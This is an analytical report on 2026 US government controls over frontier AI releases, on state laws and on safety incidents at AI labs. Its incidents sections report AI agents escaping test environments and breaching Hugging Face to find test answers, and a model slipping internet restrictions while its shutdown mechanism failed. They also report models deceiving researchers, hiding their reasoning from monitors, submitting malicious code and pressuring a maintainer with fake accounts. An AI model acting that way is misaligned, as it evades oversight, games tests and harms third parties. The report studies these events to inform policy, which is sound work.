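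The order sets firm deadlines only for government agencies, and no company has to take part. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how its model scored. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that took part and thought officials had treated it unfairly would need another law to sue under.

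Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case, so the test came almost two months before the rules were due. On June 12, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described a policy that focused on cybersecurity and national security and relied on voluntary cooperation. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic that afternoon. Companies could still expect the government to focus on cybersecurity and national security, but they now knew that officials would use compulsion if cooperation failed.

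### Who chooses the first customers

When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, it was unclear whether government approval of customers was a one-time arrangement. On July 17, CNBC reported that it was becoming normal practice. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now dictating which organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, ChinaTechNews' 2026 reprint of the CNBC report). Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, as OpenAI had for Daybreak, its program for cybersecurity partners. One source said such programs would now need explicit government approval for each partner.

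A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that companies chose whether to take part in meetings and tests and decided when and how widely to release their models.

CNBC's source linked the new control to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week to find and fix software flaws. The June 2 order calls for a clearinghouse only to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Under a separate clause, developers and officials choose trusted partners together, voluntarily. If CNBC's source was right, the administration was using the clearinghouse for more than the order describes.

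The lists matter commercially because both labs had often given major business customers early access to their best models. If officials choose the partners, a lab can no longer promise that access to win a large contract.

Later launches only partly support CNBC's report. The three labs launched nine flagships between July 24 and November 18, and only three of them (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon) began with selected users. Anthropic launched four, all without restrictions. Approval of partner lists may therefore apply only when a company chooses to hold a preview, which would leave it free to launch directly to the public as Anthropic did. The three restricted launches don't prove government control either. OpenAI had its own reason to be careful with Astra, since it thought the model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking.

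### The August framework

Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House reviewed its finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The framework kept the voluntary review of up to 30 days, and in return the government accepted conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

Because the White House did not publish the framework, the four companies at those meetings knew more about what to expect than other developers did. Even they could not plan around the threshold, because it was classified. A company could ask officials whether its model was above the threshold, but asking would draw attention to the model. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarized a Politico report, industry representatives had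 been wary in June of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to the labs said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

It is hard to tell whether companies used the framework for any of the eight flagships they launched between September and November. Google released Neon only 21 days after Carbon, so it either submitted Neon for review before Carbon came out, had a review shorter than the full 30 days, or skipped the review. If officials required a full 30-day review that could start only after the previous launch, Google could not keep to its plan for almost monthly releases.

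### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. The company should also make sure its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
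- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

The concern about unintended access came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Google, Nvidia and xAI accepted the same terms, so failures at some companies led others to make commitments. The June order, by contrast, had applied to a single named company.

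The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Companies that had feared in June that voluntary terms would become mandatory could find some support for that fear in this passage.

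The first deadlines came more than two months later, on December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by December 31 they would hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committee has the weakest deadline, since each company will only "aim" to have it meet by the end of January.

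Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The deadlines it does set do not tie audits to launches, so a company can meet all of them and still release a model that its auditor has never examined. Google released Carbon and Neon, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after signing the Accord but before any of its deadlines.

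The officials in charge had changed too. In June the main figures had been Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but the task force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December, companies would have had to work out again whom to contact.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Rivals could also have concluded that Anthropic's politics had caused its trouble. The Pentagon had acted against the company months before the June order, and not because of a safety failure. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude.

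OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said it included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits were close to Anthropic's, the dispute was at least partly about how Anthropic handled the negotiations or how officials saw the company.

The first court rulings favored different sides. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its speech. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Rivals could conclude from these preliminary rulings that a company could win in court against this kind of sanction, but might have to remain under part of it during the case.

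The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to the government and its contractors but did not stop the company from releasing Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. The June order was the first government action to take an Anthropic model off the market, and some observers thought politics played a part in that too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, wrote that the company might have avoided the June crisis with a different approach to political communication.

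The GPT-5.6 case should have changed how rivals judged their own risk. Suppose that in mid-June Google thought two explanations of the government's behavior were equally likely. Under the first, officials have an 80 percent chance of restricting any model as good at hacking as Mythos. Under the second, they mainly target companies they dislike, and have only a 20 percent chance of restricting such a model from a company on good terms with them. Officials then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. That request is four times as likely under the first explanation, so Google should now consider that explanation 80 percent likely. If Google is also on good terms with officials, its estimate of the chance that they will restrict its next flagship rises from 50 percent to 68 percent.

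These numbers are invented, and both explanations can be partly true. Officials might worry about hacking ability at every company but be gentler with a company they trust. That would fit the request to OpenAI and the threat of prosecution against Anthropic, although Anthropic's model was already on the market and OpenAI's was not.

By the autumn, Anthropic's politics were less useful for predicting what would happen to its models. Basu called Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's political movement, yet Anthropic signed the Accord on the same terms as everyone else and released its autumn flagships without a restricted preview. Its rivals still seemed to consider political relations worth some effort. Kahn cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, and noted that such a deal could strengthen the company's relationship with the administration.

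### The dispute over informal licensing

Critics say the government runs a licensing system without admitting it. Kahn described it as "essentially a licensing regime", with opaque rules that officials seemed to be making up as they went. A formal license has published criteria, a deadline for a decision and usually a way to appeal. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico that the industry needed a formal process rather than "a one-off license process" for each release. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based". He blamed officials' earlier dismissal of AI risks, which had left them without the experts or preparation they now needed.

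Without criteria, it is also hard to show that officials treat companies equally. They can favor a lab by approving its customers quickly, or a customer by listing it ahead of its competitors. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) that the power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The best support for his argument is the Pentagon's designation, which a judge found was probably retaliatory.

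The critics' economic predictions have held up less well. Khan said in late June that the administration had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' profits. But the three labs launched a flagship every 16 days on average between GPT-5.6's preview and November 18, compared with every 22 days over the seven months before. Investors still put a record sum into Anthropic's November listing. There was no moratorium after the first weeks, though releases might have come even faster without the restrictions.

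Damage to customers' trust is harder to measure and may last longer. Kahn wrote that customers, especially in Europe, had learned from the June order that relying on American models for anything essential might be unwise. More US businesses were also talking about open models, and the most capable of those were Chinese. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Customers can switch to another American lab when one is restricted, but they have a reason to look abroad if they fear restrictions on all of them.

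The first argument for the administration's approach is speed. Writing a formal regulation usually takes many months, and each lab may release several new flagships in that time. If a model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, officials who wait for a finished rule may act too late. Delaying a release also gives defenders time to repair those flaws before attackers get an equally capable model, which Kahn thought was probably only months away. This argument works better for the GPT-5.6 preview than for the order against Anthropic, because the order initially took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well.

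Supporters can also point out that the delays were short. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, and the government delayed GPT-5.6 by two weeks at most. Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro for longer than that because it was weak at coding. But a delay a company chooses is easier to plan for than one imposed with 90 minutes' notice. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their products could not prepare for the shutdown as they could have for a late launch.

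The need for speed is a stronger reason for an emergency power than for secrecy afterward. By August, officials had a finished framework and could have published its procedures without revealing the classified tests. Doing so would have addressed part of Lekas's complaint with little risk to security.

### What state laws require

State laws give companies more predictable duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect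 at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These duties apply to every large developer and do not change when a rival has an accident. Google must publish its framework whether or not officials are angry with Anthropic, so it can build compliance into its release plans months ahead. None of these duties requires a developer to ask a state for permission to release a model, so they have little direct effect on q.

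California's SB 53 can affect how a company prepares a launch, because it requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, it broke a promise but not a law. Doing the same with a new frontier model can now break California law.

State penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 20 minutes of Anthropic's usage-based sales at its early 2026 pace. The June order cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales of its best model. On financial grounds alone, a company would worry far more about an unwritten federal rule than about the state laws.

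The Accord and the Illinois law both call for outside audits. The Accord's signatories promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, more than a year before Illinois will require audits, but the government cannot take them to court if they don't. Illinois can enforce its requirement, but the labs will probably have replaced every model now on sale by the time the first audits are due.

Companies know what the three state laws require of them, but those laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would set up a federal system and temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

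## The safety incidents of 2026 and what rivals did next

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June because of a weakness in a product already on sale. OpenAI's accidents between July and September began inside the company, during model training and testing. OpenAI's rivals had to work out whether their own models could escape in the same way, and whether holding back a product would make an escape less likely.

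### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. Agents running on these models worked together, without permission, to break into some of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, mainly to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general sale, also took part.

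Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or the availability of its products. Unlike Anthropic's customers in June, OpenAI's customers therefore had no immediate reason to look for another supplier.

Some of the causes were specific to OpenAI. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI was also not running its usual monitoring on these tests. It later estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. A rival with better practices could reasonably have thought itself safer. But any lab might share the other causes. Training had rewarded some attempts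 to cheat, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

Right after the discovery, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access, then let tasks resume one at a time. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and had not started it by August 26.

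Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, called the pause an "indefinite training halt", which fits only the largest run. The disruption was still considerable, and Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Sources News that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

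OpenAI also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A rival that copied this system would have less computing power left for research and customers.

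The accident was one of OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down. The other was Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so part of the slowdown would have happened without the accident. By August 18, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

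### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after disclosing the pause. Businesses got access first, giving them time to fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Semafor compared the launch to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Constellation Research listed individual subscribers among those who would get Astra later.

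OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold eight days before Astra's launch, so that run was probably meant for a later model. A training pause mostly delays products after the next release, so OpenAI could pause training and still launch Astra.

OpenAI never gave an earlier date for Astra, so the length of any delay is unknown. Astra launched 44 days after OpenAI's admission on July 21, so the accident and the Critical rating together could have delayed the launch by about six weeks at most. The actual delay was probably shorter, because Astra came 69 days after GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's three previous gaps between flagships had averaged 66 days.

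The safety evidence at launch was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to check, because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI had made monitoring of that reasoning one of its main safeguards after July.

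According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), OpenAI published comparisons of Astra with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5.1 had come out two days earlier, and Google's next flagship was still almost four weeks away, so Anthropic was the only one of the two rivals with a new flagship to sell while Astra was late.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search, but the model found a gap in the restrictions and connected to a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

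OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that this training was safe enough to go ahead. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July were insufficient. The mechanism for shutting the model down also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). For a rival, this was in one respect more worrying than the July breach, because OpenAI had lost control of a model's internet access even after spending two months and a great deal of money on containment.

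The second pause lasted until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI said that its frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company had also extended monitoring to every internal use involving tools.

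This pause was broader than the one in August, but it didn't stop OpenAI's launches either. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days after the escape and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that. Rivals therefore still faced new competition while OpenAI repaired its systems, at least among cheaper models.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the flagship planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,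 and accessed apps*.

These reasons came from the tests, not from the escape eight days earlier, which involved what TechSpot called an internal research model. The July breach may still have contributed. Afterward, OpenAI required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and with GPT-6 Astra it introduced an alignment test that could block a model even from internal use. A model with the same faults might have passed the tests OpenAI used in the spring. To check, someone would have to run GPT-6.1 Astra through those tests and compare its results with those of models OpenAI released then.

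The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it was not yet claiming to meet the standard used in aviation or nuclear power.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out by November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have. OpenAI later said that its pause in training and evaluation had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished flagship, probably hurt it more, because customers could have bought that model within weeks, while the pause delayed future models. The Associated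 Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow development of autonomous systems until safety measures caught up.

### What Anthropic said and did

After OpenAI revealed its role in the breach, Anthropic and Meta discovered similar breaches by their own models, as Dupré reported on August 20. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led the other labs to look, but the breaches themselves probably had a common cause. The labs were training agents in similar ways and giving them similar tests, and at about the same time their models were becoming good enough at hacking to escape.

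In September, Dario Amodei also argued that every frontier lab should act as if OpenAI's incident "had happened to them". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities: the breach, and AI's increasing ability to help build its successors. He expected some people to dismiss the breach because nobody was hurt, and others because they saw it as one company's failure. He answered that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other labs, including his own.

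Amodei also worried that within six to twelve months such a group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his personal judgment and is much more speculative than his claim that other labs shared the problem.

How far a rival should follow his advice depends on what mainly caused the breach. If it was mainly that OpenAI missed warnings and left monitoring off, a lab with better procedures could learn from the breach without treating it as its own. If it was mainly that capable agents learn to cheat and can find unknown flaws, good procedures would give less protection. The discoveries at Anthropic and Meta support Amodei's view, and so does OpenAI's second escape, which happened after the company had improved its procedures.

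Amodei had a commercial reason to tell customers that the breach was OpenAI's problem, so his admission that Anthropic had similar incidents makes him more credible. But a slower race would also have helped Anthropic commercially by making its lead easier to keep, since it had the top-ranked model for most of that summer and autumn.

Anthropic's launches did not slow in the weeks after the breach. It released Opus 5 on July 24, three days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic is very unlikely to have thoroughly reviewed its own test environments in that time, but the model was presumably ready, and the accident had not involved an Anthropic product. Anthropic released three more models in September, the same month as Amodei's essay.

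This was consistent with his definition of pacing, which he wrote does not mean halting training or technical progress. His only immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which does not require delaying launches. Still, readers who took the essay to mean that Anthropic would release models less often saw no evidence of this in September.

Anthropic's next flagship, Fable 5.2, came 48 days after Opus 5.5. That was the company's longest gap since April, but only three days longer than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The longer gap could reflect extra safety work or ordinary variation.

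### What Google said and did

Google had no new flagship model ready when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its summer plan for almost monthly releases was meant to match its rivals' pace, not to respond to the breach.

Google responded most clearly to its rivals' accidents on September 29, when it signed the White House Accord and promised to prevent unintended access. The next day it launched Gemini 4 Argon as a limited preview. Google may have restricted the release in reaction to OpenAI's accidents, but Anthropic had set a precedent with its Mythos preview in April, well before those accidents.

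Google released Argon two days after OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so at most Google could have moved its announcement in response. Google launched four models in the seven weeks to November 18, including the flagships Argon, Carbon and Neon, which is close to the pace it had planned in July.

Google benefited from OpenAI's trouble even if Google did nothing differently. Carbon took first place in late October, the month OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and led GPT-6 Astra by only two points. If GPT-6.1 Astra had arrived on time and scored three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, Carbon would not have taken first place.

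### Launches before and after the accidents

The table counts the three companies' flagship launches before and after OpenAI's two escapes became public. Rivals could react to the July breach from July 21 and to the September escape from about September 26, when Kahn's report appeared. Each "after" period runs to December 5, and the matching "before" period is equally long.

| Company | 137 days before July 21 | 137 days after | 70 days before September 26 | 70 days after |
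|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The total rose after both accidents, but Google accounts for the whole increase in September and most of it in July. Without Google, the count rises from five to six after July 21 and falls from four to two after September 26. The same three Google launches appear in both "after" columns, so the two comparisons are not independent evidence that rivals sped up.

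These numbers could easily be due to chance. If each of the 14 launches around July 21 had been equally likely to fall on either side of that date, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42 percent of the time. The September result for Anthropic is even less reliable because it depends on the choice of start date. Counting from September 20, the day of the escape, moves Opus 5.5 into the "after" period and changes Anthropic's count from three before and one after to two before and two after.

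The counts suggest that Google was more likely keeping to its schedule than rushing to exploit OpenAI's trouble. Anthropic kept roughly its usual pace after July and may have slowed a little in the autumn. Neither company visibly delayed a flagship in response to the July breach, but outsiders would not notice if an unannounced launch slipped by a week or two.

Faster AI development could also hide a slowdown. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were doing more of the work of building new ones. A lab that added three weeks of safety checks to each model could still have launched more often than in the spring if it was finishing models sooner.

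Launch dates are a poor measure of how seriously a lab took the breach, because the danger arose before release. OpenAI found that the research model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls ChatGPT uses. Delaying a finished product does little to prevent an accident in a test environment, so p in the release rule barely falls during the wait and the delay has little benefit. A rival that followed Amodei's advice might pause its training, rebuild its test environments and still launch the finished model on time.

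The effects of such a pause would appear later, in the models the lab was still training. Opus 5 cannot show whether Anthropic changed its training in August, and even the autumn flagships may have been far along by then. The best evidence would be a comparison of each lab's internal schedule from before July 21 with what it did afterward. Records of stopped training runs and of staff moved to security work would also be more useful than another launch date.

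### Anthropic's model in a British test

In October, Anthropic also had to explain an accident that had happened in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. During the test, the model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off.

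The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

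OpenAI could not credibly present this as a problem with Claude alone because, by its own account, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests. In one, the model used an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it used a public networking service to try to get into the simulated system it was supposed to attack.

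The institute said the test itself may have contributed to the behavior, because nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do with open internet access. If unclear instructions affected both companies' models, that shared cause partly explains why the models behaved similarly, and neither company's accident explains the other's. A better test would give several labs' models the same clear limits and compare how often each model broke them.

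The institute published its account of Mythos 5 about three months after the test, so outsiders had little chance to respond sooner. OpenAI and Google both launched flagships in mid-November, in keeping with their recent pace. As with the Hugging Face breach, the main lesson was about how labs and testers contain agents, and a company can act on that lesson without rescheduling a launch.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

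OpenAI's accidents also drew in the Australian government, which had no part in the June dispute. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began preparing tougher measures on AI.

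Australian officials waited between two and four months to hear about the breach. California's reporting deadline is 15 days, though it does not cover reports to foreign governments. The delay looks worse if OpenAI knew about the breach in June than if it discovered the breach only while reviewing old records after July. Either way, Australian officials could not check their systems for damage in the meantime, and other labs could not use the case to check their own agents before the Hugging Face breach.

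The case shows how an accident with minor effects can raise q, the chance of a government restriction, for companies that had nothing to do with it. An Australian rule on reporting or testing would probably cover Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. It would be less likely to change a global launch date than a US order, which can stop a model everywhere, as Anthropic found in June. Under an Australian rule, a lab could release a model elsewhere first and add Australia later.

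## What companies do on their own to forestall intervention

Australia's government began preparing tougher measures on AI after an accident at OpenAI, and those measures would probably cover OpenAI's rivals too. Companies that expect new rules can limit themselves first, hoping that officials and voters will see less need to act. Economists have studied this strategy for decades, often in polluting industries.

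### Why partial restraint can stop a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies can prevent a campaign for a new law without giving its supporters everything they want. Supporters have to organize, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Companies therefore only have to offer enough that the rest isn't worth fighting for. The supporters can end up better off too, because they get part of what they wanted without having to campaign for it.

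The three economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases when membership in conservation groups grew, and the economists treated that growth as a sign that regulation was more likely. Membership is an imperfect measure, though, because members can also put pressure on companies as customers, neighbors or employees.

A simplified version of the theory shows how much restraint companies need. Suppose a law would be worth v to its supporters, a campaign would cost them k, and it would succeed with probability a. If companies voluntarily deliver a share x of what the law would achieve, winning adds only (1 − x)v. The campaign stops being worthwhile when a(1 − x)v is no more than k, so the smallest share that prevents it is

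x = 1 − k/(av).

In the invented example below, v is 100. Obeying the law would cost the companies 80, and partial measures cost proportionally less.

| Situation | Chance of success (a) | Campaign cost (k) | Share needed (x) | Cost of restraint | Expected cost of the law | Companies' best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 50% | 30 | 40% | 32 | 40 | Restrain themselves |
| After an accident | 90% | 30 | 67% | 53 | 72 | Restrain themselves more |
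| Supporters already organized | 50% | 10 | 80% | 64 | 40 | Risk the law |

After an accident, companies have to give up more to forestall intervention, but doing so is still worthwhile. When supporters of intervention are already organized, as they may be after winning an election, companies would have to give up so much that they do better to risk intervention.

The example treats the companies as a single actor, but each would prefer to leave the restraint to its rivals, since they all benefit if no campaign happens. One company's restraint may also achieve little. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programs. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

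### How well the theory fits the labs

Voluntary restraint can prevent a law only if the threat of the law is credible, the law's supporters can see the restraint, and the restraint burdens companies less than the law would.

The threat of government intervention was credible by the autumn of 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), a backlash against AI helped define the November midterm elections, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said AI regulation would be a top priority for his party's new majority. A strict federal law was still far from certain, because President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

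Outsiders can see only some of a company's restraint. They can tell whether it has put a model on sale, but not whether it has delayed a training run or moved staff to safety work. The cost of this restraint is just as hard to judge, because companies don't publish the value of the work they give up and no one knows what a federal law would require.

The theory applies less well to the Commerce Department. A campaign for a law can take years, but in June Commerce sent Anthropic a letter only a day after Amazon's report. In the formula, k was close to zero, so x had to be close to 100 percent. Partial measures won't deter an official with that power, so a company has to convince him that the model is safe enough or that acting would cause him other problems.

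### Restricted releases and early access for officials

The labs restrain themselves most visibly by offering a dangerous model only to chosen customers. Anthropic did this in April with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak. The lab gives up sales to everyone else, but it keeps some of its most valuable customers and gets publicity for the model. Officials can check such a limit fairly easily by asking for the list of customers.

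Glasswing may have delayed government intervention. Commerce took no public action during the two months when only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, and it acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with the same kind of abilities, to the public. But the arrangement might not have lasted even without that release, because the National Security Agency already wanted emergency controls and Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding partners they had not approved.

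Officials then adopted the labs' own method, using lists of trusted customers for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. The labs had made it easier for officials to ask for a restricted launch by showing that one could work.

Showing a model to officials before launch is less of a burden, since the company can continue its own tests while they examine it. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include testing by government institutes in the US and Britain. The company also gave US officials early access to Fable 5, but it still received the order. OpenAI's month of talks before GPT-5.6 may have helped it get a request rather than a letter threatening prosecution, although the letter to Anthropic had already made that threat clear.

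### Evaluators inside the labs

Officials and outside testers usually saw a finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the lab with access like an employee's, could in principle check those procedures.

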